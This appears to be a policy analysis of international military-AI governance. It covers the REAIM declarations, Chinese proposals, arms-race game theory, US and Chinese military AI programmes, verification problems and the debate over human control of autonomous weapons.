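Much of the text consists of acknowledgements. The participants recognised that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" the consequences of military AI, and noted that human oversight is limited by people's time and capacity. Their firmest promise was to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI. They also invited states to write national strategies, and affirmed that armed forces should collect, use and delete data, including training data, in line with international law.

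The participants warned, much as China had in 2021, that premature adoption of AI without enough testing may cause inadvertent harm. In the same sentence, they warned that failure to adopt AI in time "may result in a military disadvantage". Because of this compromise behind "responsible use", a general could cite the sentence either to delay a system or to hurry it.

The modest wording helped attract both major powers. Courthouse News reported that the United States and China signed, while about twenty of the attending states had not signed by the end of the conference. The Dutch foreign minister put the number of endorsing countries at more than 60 on the day (Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*), but the later official count is 58.

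### The Blueprint for Action of 2024

The second summit, REAIM (2024) in Seoul, produced a 20-point Blueprint for Action that was more specific about the dangers. The endorsing states named an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. They also listed five kinds of application that deserve particular attention: weapons, decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.

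They added that people should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces. Human involvement should include measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force", and humans should keep control of decisions on nuclear weapons. They also called for strong controls to keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors", a group the text does not define.

More than 90 states sent representatives, and 61 supported the document, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The total later rose to 63, including the United States. China was one of roughly 30 attending states that did not support it, Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. Just Security attributes China's refusal mainly to the nuclear language.

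Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans told Lee that the first summit had been about shared understanding and that the second was moving towards action. *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues, however, that the blueprint will achieve little unless governments pay to carry it out.

### The Global Commission and "Responsible by Design"

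Between the second and third summits, GC REAIM, a commission the Dutch foreign ministry had set up in 2023, tried to turn the summit language into practical advice. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), is the work of a chair, Byung-se Yun, and 17 commissioners, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Michael Horowitz.

The title refers to the idea that developers should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the first design stage, and that armed forces should organise themselves accordingly. For instance, the designers of a targeting program might decide at the start that it must show an officer the evidence behind each recommendation. Adding that feature after the army has bought the program would be harder, and might be impossible if the model cannot produce such evidence.

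The commission set out three guiding principles: military AI must comply with international law; structured design and testing must keep ultimate responsibility for critical decisions with human operators; and institutions must train and support the people involved so that they can make informed choices.

Its five main recommendations were to:

- base military AI on international law and ethical principles;
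- agree, in legally binding form, that humans will decide on the use of nuclear weapons;
- adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, with training and rigorous testing;
- establish a permanent dialogue among states, companies and civil society;
- create a central network of experts to help states that lack their own.

### Pathways to Action in 2026

REAIM's third document, Pathways to Action, came out of the February 2026 summit in A Coruña. Its 28 paragraphs contain more practical detail than the first two texts. The organisers intended this, because the Blueprint gave governments little help with implementation. Six parts of the document would affect how an armed force works.

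*Accountability.* States and individuals remain accountable for actions and omissions throughout a system's life. Armed forces should avoid "accountability gaps", in which nobody is held responsible for a result, by setting out clear chains of command and writing responsibility into doctrine, rules of engagement and the design of interfaces. This principle is more precise than the Chinese formula that "humankind" bears final responsibility, because it calls for *individual* responsibility for operations. It does not settle how to divide blame if a programmer mislabelled the training data, an analyst accepted the resulting target and a commander approved the strike.

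Decision-support software that recommends targets or actions should "support, not replace" human judgement. The right degree of human involvement depends on the operation, the function, the technology and human factors such as training and fatigue. The mention of fatigue is useful because a tired officer may approve one recommendation after another without judging any of them. But the text sets no minimum decision time or maximum number of targets per hour, so each armed force can decide for itself what is appropriate.

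Operators and their superiors should go through a structured period of training and familiarisation before using a system in operations. Military personnel should also help develop and test the system. The Call to Action recognises only a general need for education and training.

Armed forces should keep records throughout a system's life, report incidents and learn from them. They should also consider digital forensics and clear procedures for investigations. After a mistaken strike, a good log could show what the software recommended, what evidence the officer opened and how long the officer spent on it. The text does not oblige governments to share such logs with anyone outside.

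Each state should consider appointing an official as its national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate the work across departments and with other countries. This is among the cheapest of the recommendations and the easiest to verify, because it only requires checking whether a government has such an official.

As confidence-building measures, states should voluntarily share information about their policies, oversight and methods of legal review. They should also hold joint seminars and table-top exercises, explore visits to facilities, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Two of these measures apply only "where consistent with national security".

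Measures of the last kind do the most good between rivals, but few neighbouring rivals have both signed. Spain's list of endorsing states includes Pakistan but not India, and South Korea but not North Korea. Greece and Türkiye are among the exceptions.

The new document is also narrower than the Blueprint in some respects. It omits the arms race, nuclear weapons and the phrase about human control over the use of force, and refers instead to human "judgement" and "involvement". RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds that it adopts only two of the Global Commission's five recommendations, leaving out the nuclear agreement, the permanent dialogue and the expert network. This slightly understates what the text offers on the expert network, since it mentions knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts. The nuclear omission is clear, and RSIS attributes it to the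 reluctance of nuclear-armed states to accept conditions on their arsenals.

### Who endorsed which document

| Document | United States | China | Endorsing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | Yes, but suspended its work on it in 2025 | No | 32 on 1 November 2023; 47 later that month; 54 in March 2024 |
| Call to Action, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | More than 50 (58 in the later count) |
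| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Yes | No | 61 on 12 September 2024; 63 in the later count |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | No | No | 35 of the 85 attending on 5 February 2026; 40 by 26 February; 45 by July |

The last figure comes from the official list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The list includes three nuclear-armed states: France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom.

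The rise from 35 to 45 shows that some governments needed more time, but the total is still well below 2024's. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports several explanations from the summit. Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where it would lead, made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while adversaries remain free. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

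Spain's list fits the first two explanations. Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia had endorsed the American declaration in 2023 but were not on the list in July 2026. All three depend heavily on American protection and border Russia or Ukraine. This evidence is only circumstantial, since their governments may have had other reasons.

These explanations come mostly from other participants, not from the United States and China, the two largest absentees. The United States probably did not sign because the administration objects to international regimes, as it has said elsewhere. Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang's complaint about vague terms is less convincing as an explanation for China, which had joined the other signatories of the Call to Action in stressing "the paramount importance of the responsible use of AI". The later texts placed much greater demands on signatories, a bigger change than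 any in the vocabulary.

### How the vocabulary compares with China's

The Chinese texts overlap a good deal with the American and REAIM texts on the conduct of armed forces. China, the United States under its previous administration and the REAIM states all accepted that humans remain responsible, that humanitarian law applies, that operators need training and that governments should assess risks beforehand. The Blueprint also calls for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" that does not hamper innovation, which is close to what China calls agile governance. A legal adviser could draft one set of instructions that satisfies these parts of both sides' texts.

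The disagreement is mostly about power between states. China asks others not to seek absolute military advantage. The declaration and the REAIM texts do not, and participants in the Call to Action treated falling behind as a danger in its own right. An army could follow every American measure and still build an AI force large enough to frighten its neighbours. China's texts address that problem. The American measures leave it out, which makes them easier to apply.

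"Hegemony" is also a Chinese term. The nearest equivalent in the REAIM texts is the Blueprint's reference to the UN Charter, which already prohibits aggression. The Charter has the advantage of being law, while "hegemony" has no agreed definition.

China wants governments to remove man-made barriers to technology access. The Blueprint instead supports controls to stop irresponsible actors from acquiring military AI, as long as the controls do not undermine fair access to the benefits of *non-military* AI. That distinction is hard to maintain because the same chips can be used to train a medical model or a targeting model. Pathways to Action moves slightly towards the Chinese position by encouraging technology cooperation and recognising "existing asymmetries" between countries, but it does not mention export controls.

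China wants the UN to be the main channel for making rules, while the REAIM states describe their summits as a complement to UN work and emphasise what companies, engineers and officers can contribute to them.

### The dispute over forums outside the UN

Bruun and colleagues found that the Secretary-General's 2025 report included the view that initiatives outside the UN are useful but risk fragmenting the field and undermining more inclusive efforts. Just Security warned in July 2026 that scattered talks also cause confusion and a loss of momentum. Diplomats already have to attend working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. The burden is heaviest for small delegations, which cannot send a specialist to every meeting.

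Russia's criticism is harsher. At the UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026, its delegation called the REAIM process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else. Russia has an obvious grievance because it was not invited, but the way the texts were written gives its criticism some support. A government that took no part in writing them has little reason to feel bound by them.

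Horowitz and Kahn give the best-developed reply in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. They argue that UN talks move at a "glacial pace" and concentrate on restrictions, while armed forces are already fielding AI and want to know how to use it safely. They see REAIM as a bridge between the two, and think medium-sized powers should keep it going whether or not the United States and China take part. They also suggest that the summits take over the training and assistance that the American declaration used to organise. Horowitz sat on the Global Commission, so he is not a neutral judge of the process, but the dates support the point about speed. REAIM produced three texts in three years, each more detailed than the last, while the parties to the much older Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are still arguing about what kind of instrument to write.

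It is less certain that the guidance is usable. Much of it is worded as "consider" and "encourage", and there is no public record yet of which signatories have appointed a focal point or introduced audit trails. The companies taking part know the technology better than diplomats do, but they also sell it. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) discusses the risk that firms will shape the rules to suit themselves.

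REAIM's two founders also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI, and the summits have supplied the UN with proposals rather than drawing states away from it, which weakens the charge of fragmentation. Closing the summits would not bring the United States back either, because its government has rejected a UN role more firmly than it has rejected REAIM. Moving everything to the UN would give Russia and China a forum they accept, but according to Just Security, Russia might take part partly to block results it dislikes. A consensus rule might attract both Russia and the United States, as it does in the CCW.

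On balance, the critics' concern about legitimacy seems valid, as does the defenders' point about speed. The two kinds of forum can coexist if the summits concentrate on practical methods and leave binding rules to the UN. Ariga proposes that US allies that supply chips, manufacturing equipment and data could require common standards for testing, documentation and incident reporting before anyone joins their shared projects. This would create commercial pressure to follow the REAIM principles, but it would also confirm China's complaint that a small group of states is writing the rules.

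Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. RSIS recommends that future meetings issue fewer declarations and do more work on implementation. Just Security suggests giving countries of the global South better access to the people who build the technology.

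## Prudence, military advantage and the prevention of an arms race

China's principle of "prudent and responsible" military AI asks countries, above all major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage or field AI prematurely, to show self-restraint in research, and to respect other countries' security interests. China left the requests about fielding and research out of its 2025 submission to the UN, although a defence ministry could turn these into orders more easily than the other two.

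### How anyone could tell whether a state complies

Premature fielding is, in principle, the easiest breach to recognise. A government could publish when and in what conditions it tested a system, and when units received it. If a navy tested a target-recognition program only in calm, clear weather and then sent it to the North Atlantic in winter, an engineer with those records could reasonably call the fielding premature. But armed forces rarely release such records, and a commander at war can argue that delay also causes deaths.

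Self-restraint in research is harder to see. Outsiders can study budgets, patents, job advertisements and scientific papers, but these are evidence of what a state is working on and reveal little about what it has chosen not to pursue. A state that has cancelled its work on self-directing drone swarms looks much like one that has moved the work into a secret programme.

Whether a state respects others' security depends partly on what the others fear. No neutral body decides which of those fears are legitimate.

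China's texts include no measure of absolute advantage. One possibility is that a state has it if its rival could neither defend its own territory nor retaliate after an attack. Testing this would require war games with secret data from both sides, and each side would have a reason to understate its strength. It would also be difficult to separate AI's contribution from that of better radar or more ships.

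The aim is easy to establish only when a government announces it, as the United States has by calling for "dominance" in AI in its military strategy. But the United States never accepted China's principle, and a test that relies on such announcements favors governments that keep their aims secret.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of why states arm against each other even when none of them wants a war in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He observed that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The others respond, and the first state may end up poorer and no more secure.

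Jervis argues that the severity of the problem depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether other states can distinguish weapons for attack from weapons for defence. If they can, a country can fortify its border without alarming anyone. The problem is worst when attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike.

Offensive and defensive uses of military AI are hard to tell apart. A program that finds vehicles in drone footage can warn a border post of an invasion or help guide one. It is less clear whether military AI favors attack or defense. Cheap autonomous drones help an attacker reach more targets, but they could also help a small country hold off a fleet.

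### Two games of restraint

Jervis used two simple games to show when states can escape the dilemma. Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain their military AI or to race, without knowing the other's decision. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the other state's values mirror these.

| Outcome | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states restrain | 4 | 3 |
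| This state races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both states race | 2 | 2 |
| This state restrains alone | 1 | 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, although any one of them could leave to catch a hare. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. The expected values are then:

- restraining: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
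- racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is at least as good as racing when 1 + 3*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 1/2. A government that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 70% should restrain, because restraint is worth 3.1 and racing 2.7. At 30% it should race, because racing is worth 2.3 and restraint 1.9. The choice changes because the government trusts its rival less, not because it is greedier or more aggressive.

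In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Racing is better by one point whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each from joint restraint.

The games differ only in whether a state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, and a declaration's effect depends on that preference. In a stag hunt, a declaration that raises *p* from 40% to 60% changes a state's best choice from racing to restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing remains the best choice, and the declaration only increases the reward each side expects from it.

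Even in a stag hunt, a promise of restraint is weak evidence that a state will keep it. A state that secretly intends to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival also races, so it too benefits if the rival believes its promise. A promise is stronger evidence when breaking it would harm the state that made it or be visible to others.

Jervis advised changing the payoffs, for instance by reducing the harm to a state that shows restraint while its rival races. If early warning gives that state time to catch up, restraining alone might be worth 1.5 instead of 1. In the stag hunt, the confidence in the rival's restraint (*p*) that a state needs before restraining itself then falls from one-half to one-third. Early detection can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If a rival would notice and respond so quickly that racing alone were worth only 2.5, restraint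 would make sense once *p* reached two-thirds.

Repetition also helps sustain restraint, provided that each side can see what the other does. Suppose the states play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each restrains until it catches the other racing, after which both race permanently. Let *w* be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. A state that cheats gets 4 for one year and 2 a year thereafter, instead of 3 every year, so restraint holds if 3 ≥ 4(1 − *w*) + 2*w*, or *w* ≥ 1/2. Slower detection makes restraint harder to sustain, even for governments that care about the future. If the rival needs two years to notice, *w*² must be at least 1/2, so *w* must be at least about 0.71.

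### Which game governments believe they are playing

The Pentagon's leaders write as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. They call military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and want to keep "overmatch", which suggests that they would rather lead alone than accept mutual restraint. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins", and notes that China aims to lead in science and technology under its newest economic plan.

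But Lonergan also finds that both governments fear what AI could do to their security, particularly if it is used in nuclear decisions. If they fear accidents more than they value a lead, their interests may be closer to a stag hunt. Officials within one government may also disagree, since a diplomat worries about a crisis and a procurement chief about falling behind.

Two countries will end up in an arms race even if only one of them would race regardless of what the other does. Suppose the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it does better by racing whatever China does, while China is in a stag hunt, so it would rather hold back if the United States did too. The United States will race, and China, knowing this, should race as well, because it does better when both race than when it alone holds back. The same holds with the countries reversed. An outsider who sees both racing therefore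 cannot infer that both wanted to, so a government's conduct is a poor guide to whether its calls for restraint are sincere.

### What the two armed forces are doing

The American strategy is a six-page memorandum issued in January 2026 by Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). Hegseth ordered new commercial models into service within 30 days of release and set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects". In one, Swarm Forge, elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which includes the attack itself. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Each project had six months to give a first demonstration.

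The memorandum also treats caution as an obstacle. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where policies can act as "blockers", and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. The Department of War measures these projects by speed of deployment, and the memorandum sets no comparable measure for reliability, which is close to the opposite of what China means by avoiding premature use. Some of this is ordinary impatience with bureaucracy, and faster testing is not necessarily worse.

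The Department of the Air Force followed in April with its own data and AI strategies, which it described in *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* as a way to maintain "air and space dominance".

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, about 240 times the previous year's $225.9 million. But only $1 billion of this was in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion depended on a later reconciliation bill, a special budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. Breaking Defense considered such a bill unlikely to pass.

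The comparison with the previous year also exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight and covers all work on unmanned systems, including purchases, maintenance and training. Some of that money would previously have appeared under other headings. Not all of the request is for AI, since many drones still have a remote pilot. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the whole request for drones and defences against them at $75 billion, or 5% of a $1.5 trillion defence budget.

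China's counterpart is "intelligentized" warfare (智能化), the third stage of a long military modernisation. The armed forces were to mechanise first, then build information networks, and are now to use AI and related technologies throughout. According to CSET, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called this a rare opportunity to overtake competitors "on the curve". Earlier CSET research found that the Chinese military was buying AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, maintenance, navigation and target recognition. It is also reportedly developing neural networks to guide missiles and hypersonic gliders.

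China's progress in military AI is uncertain. By mid-2024 its armed forces had released no official guidance on their concepts for intelligentized warfare, and China publishes no budget figure comparable to the American one. CSET studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about obstacles to military AI, 20 of them by authors affiliated with the armed forces. Many of the authors thought China was behind the United States. They complained of poor military data, weak testing and AI systems they could not trust, and some worried that such systems would start or escalate wars, kill civilians or hit their own side.

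These articles are now several years old, and their authors may not have influenced policy. They show that prudence had supporters among Chinese defence experts as well as diplomats. But these experts usually proposed better technology as the remedy, and doubting whether a weapon works is different from deciding to go without it.

Neither country's conduct fits the principle well. The evidence against the United States is stronger, partly because it publishes more.

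### Whether "arms race" is the right term

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and military spending on it was not growing in the way that scholars' definitions of an arms race require. He also warned that the term can do harm, because states that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. In terms of the games, talk of a race lowers each side's estimate of *p*, which can cause a race.

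The argument about spending is now dated. A request for $54.6 billion is far outside normal growth, even after allowing for the consolidation, and the Department of War itself uses the phrase "AI arms race". Rivals also appear to be reacting to each other, which is the core of the idea of an arms race. The autonomous warfare group absorbed Replicator, an earlier programme meant to supply thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. The Chinese authors in CSET's sample judged their own progress largely against American forces.

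Scharre's first argument is still persuasive, however. Much of what armies do with AI, such as predicting which engine will fail, threatens nobody directly. Armies also want drones because of what they saw in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, whatever their rivals are planning. "Arms race" therefore seems a fair description of the competition in autonomous weapons and targeting software, but a misleading one for military AI as a whole. Using the term narrowly also makes the principle more practical, because negotiators could discuss limits on armed swarms but could hardly do so for a technology as general as electricity.

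### Why software is hard to verify

Inspectors can count missile silos from space because silos are large, expensive and slow to build, but a weapon's software is none of these. For example, an inspector might watch a drone operator confirm each target, as the drone's software requires. The next day, the army could install an update that lets the drone fire by itself, and its airframe, camera and radio would look the same. The army could then copy the update to ten thousand more drones at almost no cost.

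The inspector could ask to examine the code and return without notice to check that it is unchanged. But an adversary who has read the code may learn how to deceive the drone, for instance which markings make it mistake a tank for a bus. Armies will therefore be less willing to accept inspections that reveal more. Even full access might not show how the drone will behave, because nobody can examine the inside of a large neural network and reliably predict what it will do in every situation.

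A limit on hardware would be easier to check than a limit on autonomy, because large data centres use a lot of power, advanced chips come from a few factories, and observers can count drones on parade or watch them in exercises. But it would also miss a good deal, since a model small enough to run on a drone does not need a large facility after training.

### Information exchange, incident channels and the talks of 2026

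Because of these difficulties, most current proposals are for confidence-building measures. Governments could share their policies and methods of legal review, as the REAIM states have suggested, or warn one another when something goes wrong. Lonergan thinks the recent agreements between the United States and China should be assessed as measures of this kind. They might reduce the risk of accidental escalation, but they do not restrain either country's AI development or alter the balance between the two, and they have no means of enforcement or verification.

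The US and Chinese governments discussed AI several times in 2026. At the Beijing summit in May, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. That gives Washington a good reason to attend, but it may also lead Chinese officials to say little.

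Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's commerce ministry, reported that the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations. This setting was slightly odd because CFR, an American foreign policy institute, had noted that the new trade board created at the May summit appeared to leave AI, military technology and export controls "outside the room".

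During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither arrangement is specific to military AI, so a malfunctioning weapon could fall under either.

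If a software fault caused an American drone boat to ram a Chinese coastguard ship, a working hotline would let American officials explain within minutes that nobody had ordered an attack. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe them, since a real attacker would say the same thing. Records of the boat's commands would help if the American navy were willing to share them. Chinese officials would also have to take the call. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined its request for a call between the defence ministers.

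Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on American television that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), comes only from the American side. After the September visit, China had said more generally that AI must remain under human control.

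Bessent's wording would be easy to satisfy. A president who orders an air campaign is a human involved in launching it, even if software then picks every target. "Major" is also undefined. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement may still have some value as a sign that both leaders see a shared danger, which a stag hunt requires. But a statement about launching operations does not limit how fast either side builds the weapons.

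### Export controls and the resolution on peaceful uses

States could also slow an arms race by limiting who gets the technology. China and the REAIM states both support limits on proliferation, but they disagree about whether American export controls are such a limit or part of the race.

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It relaxed some controls in the months before the May summit, allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, but kept its controls on the most advanced chips, lithography equipment and military technology, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures extend to chips in data centres abroad where Chinese customers can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported.

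China's main diplomatic response is a General Assembly resolution on promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology in the context of international security, which the Assembly adopted again on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. China Radio International's Hindi service (2026) counts four Chinese drafts in the six annual sessions since 2021. According to Xinhua's report of 4 December, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the resolution makes specific demands for removing undue restrictions, and that an "iron curtain" in technology has no popular support. Guo also referred to a large majority but gave no figures. The resolution is only a recommendation, so it does not oblige the United States to license chip exports.

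China's case is strongest as it applies to countries outside the rivalry. A hospital in a poor country may need the same chips as a weapons laboratory, and a rule that treats every buyer as a suspect widens the technological gap that Guo complained of. Ariga adds that norms lose relevance when the leading developers of AI refuse to commit to responsible use while tightening access to the technology. However, China's position is inconsistent, because it uses export controls itself. It imposed them on rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and later suspended them only until November 2026.

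Supporters of the controls can reply that chips, unlike code, are physical goods that officials can count and track, and that restricting them does not depend on a rival's honesty. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said that China had ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips. This points to a drawback of the controls, which give China a reason to stop relying on suppliers that could restrict it later.

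Their effect on the arms race depends on how the leader uses the extra time they provide. A secure lead could let the United States test its weapons longer, because it would have less reason to fear being overtaken. But a lead that the rival cannot close also makes racing alone more rewarding, which pushes the leader towards the prisoner's dilemma. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models suggests that the Pentagon is not using its lead to be more cautious.

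## Human control over weapons

Almost every government in the Geneva talks accepts that people should control autonomous weapons. Even Russia, which opposes new rules, calls human control an important part of complying with the law. The governments disagree about what a person has to do, and when. "Control" can mean that an engineer decided years ago which signals a weapon would attack, or that a soldier watches through its camera and can call it back.

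### One weapon at six stages

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, homes in on signals from air-defence radars. Suppose an army has a similar weapon and wants to destroy two mobile radars before sending in its aircraft.

Human control over the munition begins with its design. Engineers give it a library of the signals that the enemy's military radars emit, and leave out those of weather and air traffic control radars. They also decide whether it carries a radio link and whether anyone can change the library after launch. The hardest choice is what the munition should do if it loses the link. If it aborts its attack, the enemy can protect its radars with a cheap jammer, but if it continues, operators can no longer stop it.

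To judge how far to rely on those choices, a commander needs to know both the munition's test results and which transmitters are in range. Suppose trials find that the munition recognises 95% of the radars it should attack and mistakes 2% of other transmitters for them. Off a busy port, with the two military radars and 100 ships' radars in range, it would on average accept 1.9 real targets and 2 ships, so about half its matches would be wrong. In an inland valley with the two military radars and five other transmitters, it would on average accept 1.9 real targets and 0.1 others, so about one match in twenty would be wrong.

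The staff planning the attack can limit the weapon's targets, the area where it operates and how long it operates. For example, they might allow it to attack one type of radar, within a square 20 kilometres on each side, for 40 minutes. These limits keep the situation close to the one the staff examined, which matters because a radar truck that was in an empty field at launch may be beside a clinic an hour later.

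Next, the commander decides whether to activate the weapon. Because the commander doesn't know where this munition will strike, they have to weigh the likely civilian harm at every place in the square where such a radar might be, rather than at one known spot, as with an ordinary guided missile.

An operator may supervise a munition after launch. This is very useful if the operator follows only one and can compare the image it sends with a map. An operator who follows twenty can do little more than wait for an alarm. In either case, people tend to trust a machine's suggestions.

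The last stage of control is the ability to stop the attack. If the weapon's dive takes ten seconds and the operator needs six to recognise an ambulance and react, that leaves a margin of four seconds, minus any delay on the link.

Control at one stage can partly make up for its absence at another. A munition without a communications link is much less worrying over an empty desert for ten minutes than over a city for six hours. But limits are based on what the staff knew at launch, so they can't account for a school bus that arrives later. In 2023 the GGE agreed on limiting a weapon's targets, duration and scope and on training its operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair later asked states whether people can exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target.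 Much of the argument over wording is about this question.

### Three formulas

Campaigners call for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Fourteen states, most of them Latin American, used it in a draft protocol in 2023. The coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be properly accountable for a weapon without such control, and that a key part of it is the user's understanding of how the system works. Bruun and colleagues think the phrase implies constant, analytical decision-making by a human. That is a demanding interpretation, and not every supporter would insist on it for a weapon that searches a small area for a few minutes.

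The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each target. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get new instructions before continuing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

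American diplomats prefer "judgment" to "control" because a person can have one without much of the other, as they explained in a 2018 working paper. An operator who approves every strike by reflex has control but exercises hardly any judgment, while a commander may use careful judgment in launching a missile that nobody can recall. They added that the directive says "appropriate" because no single level of judgment suits every context. The point about operators is fair, but the standard is hard to fail because the armed force that uses the weapon also decides what is appropriate.

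The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to combine the two with "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Bruun and colleagues found that most states endorsed the term in 2025, because they think control and judgment serve different purposes. Eleven European states had argued in a joint paper that the right kind of human involvement depends on the context. India and Israel had reservations and asked whether the term would require control during design, deployment and use alike.

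Each formula gives a different result for a radar-hunting munition with no radio link. Under the directive, the Pentagon could field it after senior review. Many supporters of meaningful human control would reject it, or accept it only within very tight limits. Under the chair's formula, it might be acceptable over the desert but not off the port, a distinction that is ethically sensible but gives an inspector little to check.

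### The Pentagon's directive and the dispute with Anthropic

President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 that ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua summary of a Washington Post report. A revision could keep the phrase about human judgment but weaken the testing and approvals that support it.

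Human control over weapons was at issue in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026, when the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for autonomous targeting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and he offered to help with research on reliability. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use, and its supporters argued that a supplier should not decide how an elected government fights.

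The supporters have a reasonable point about democratic authority, but the United States holds that existing law does not require human control as such, so a promise to use AI lawfully does little to guarantee it. The main American limit on autonomous weapons is the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive without asking Congress. Anthropic's condition would have added a limit at the testing stage that the Pentagon could not change alone. Its practical effect is less clear, because a language model is a poor choice for guiding a small munition, and the armed forces can buy other software for that.

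### Whether the law of war already requires control

Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argue that international humanitarian law (the law of war) already implicitly requires human control and judgment. The United States replies that they are useful guidance on how to comply but not legal requirements, as Bruun and colleagues report. If the law does require them, every state is bound now, including those that would never sign a treaty; otherwise, a state may choose another way to comply, such as using better sensors.

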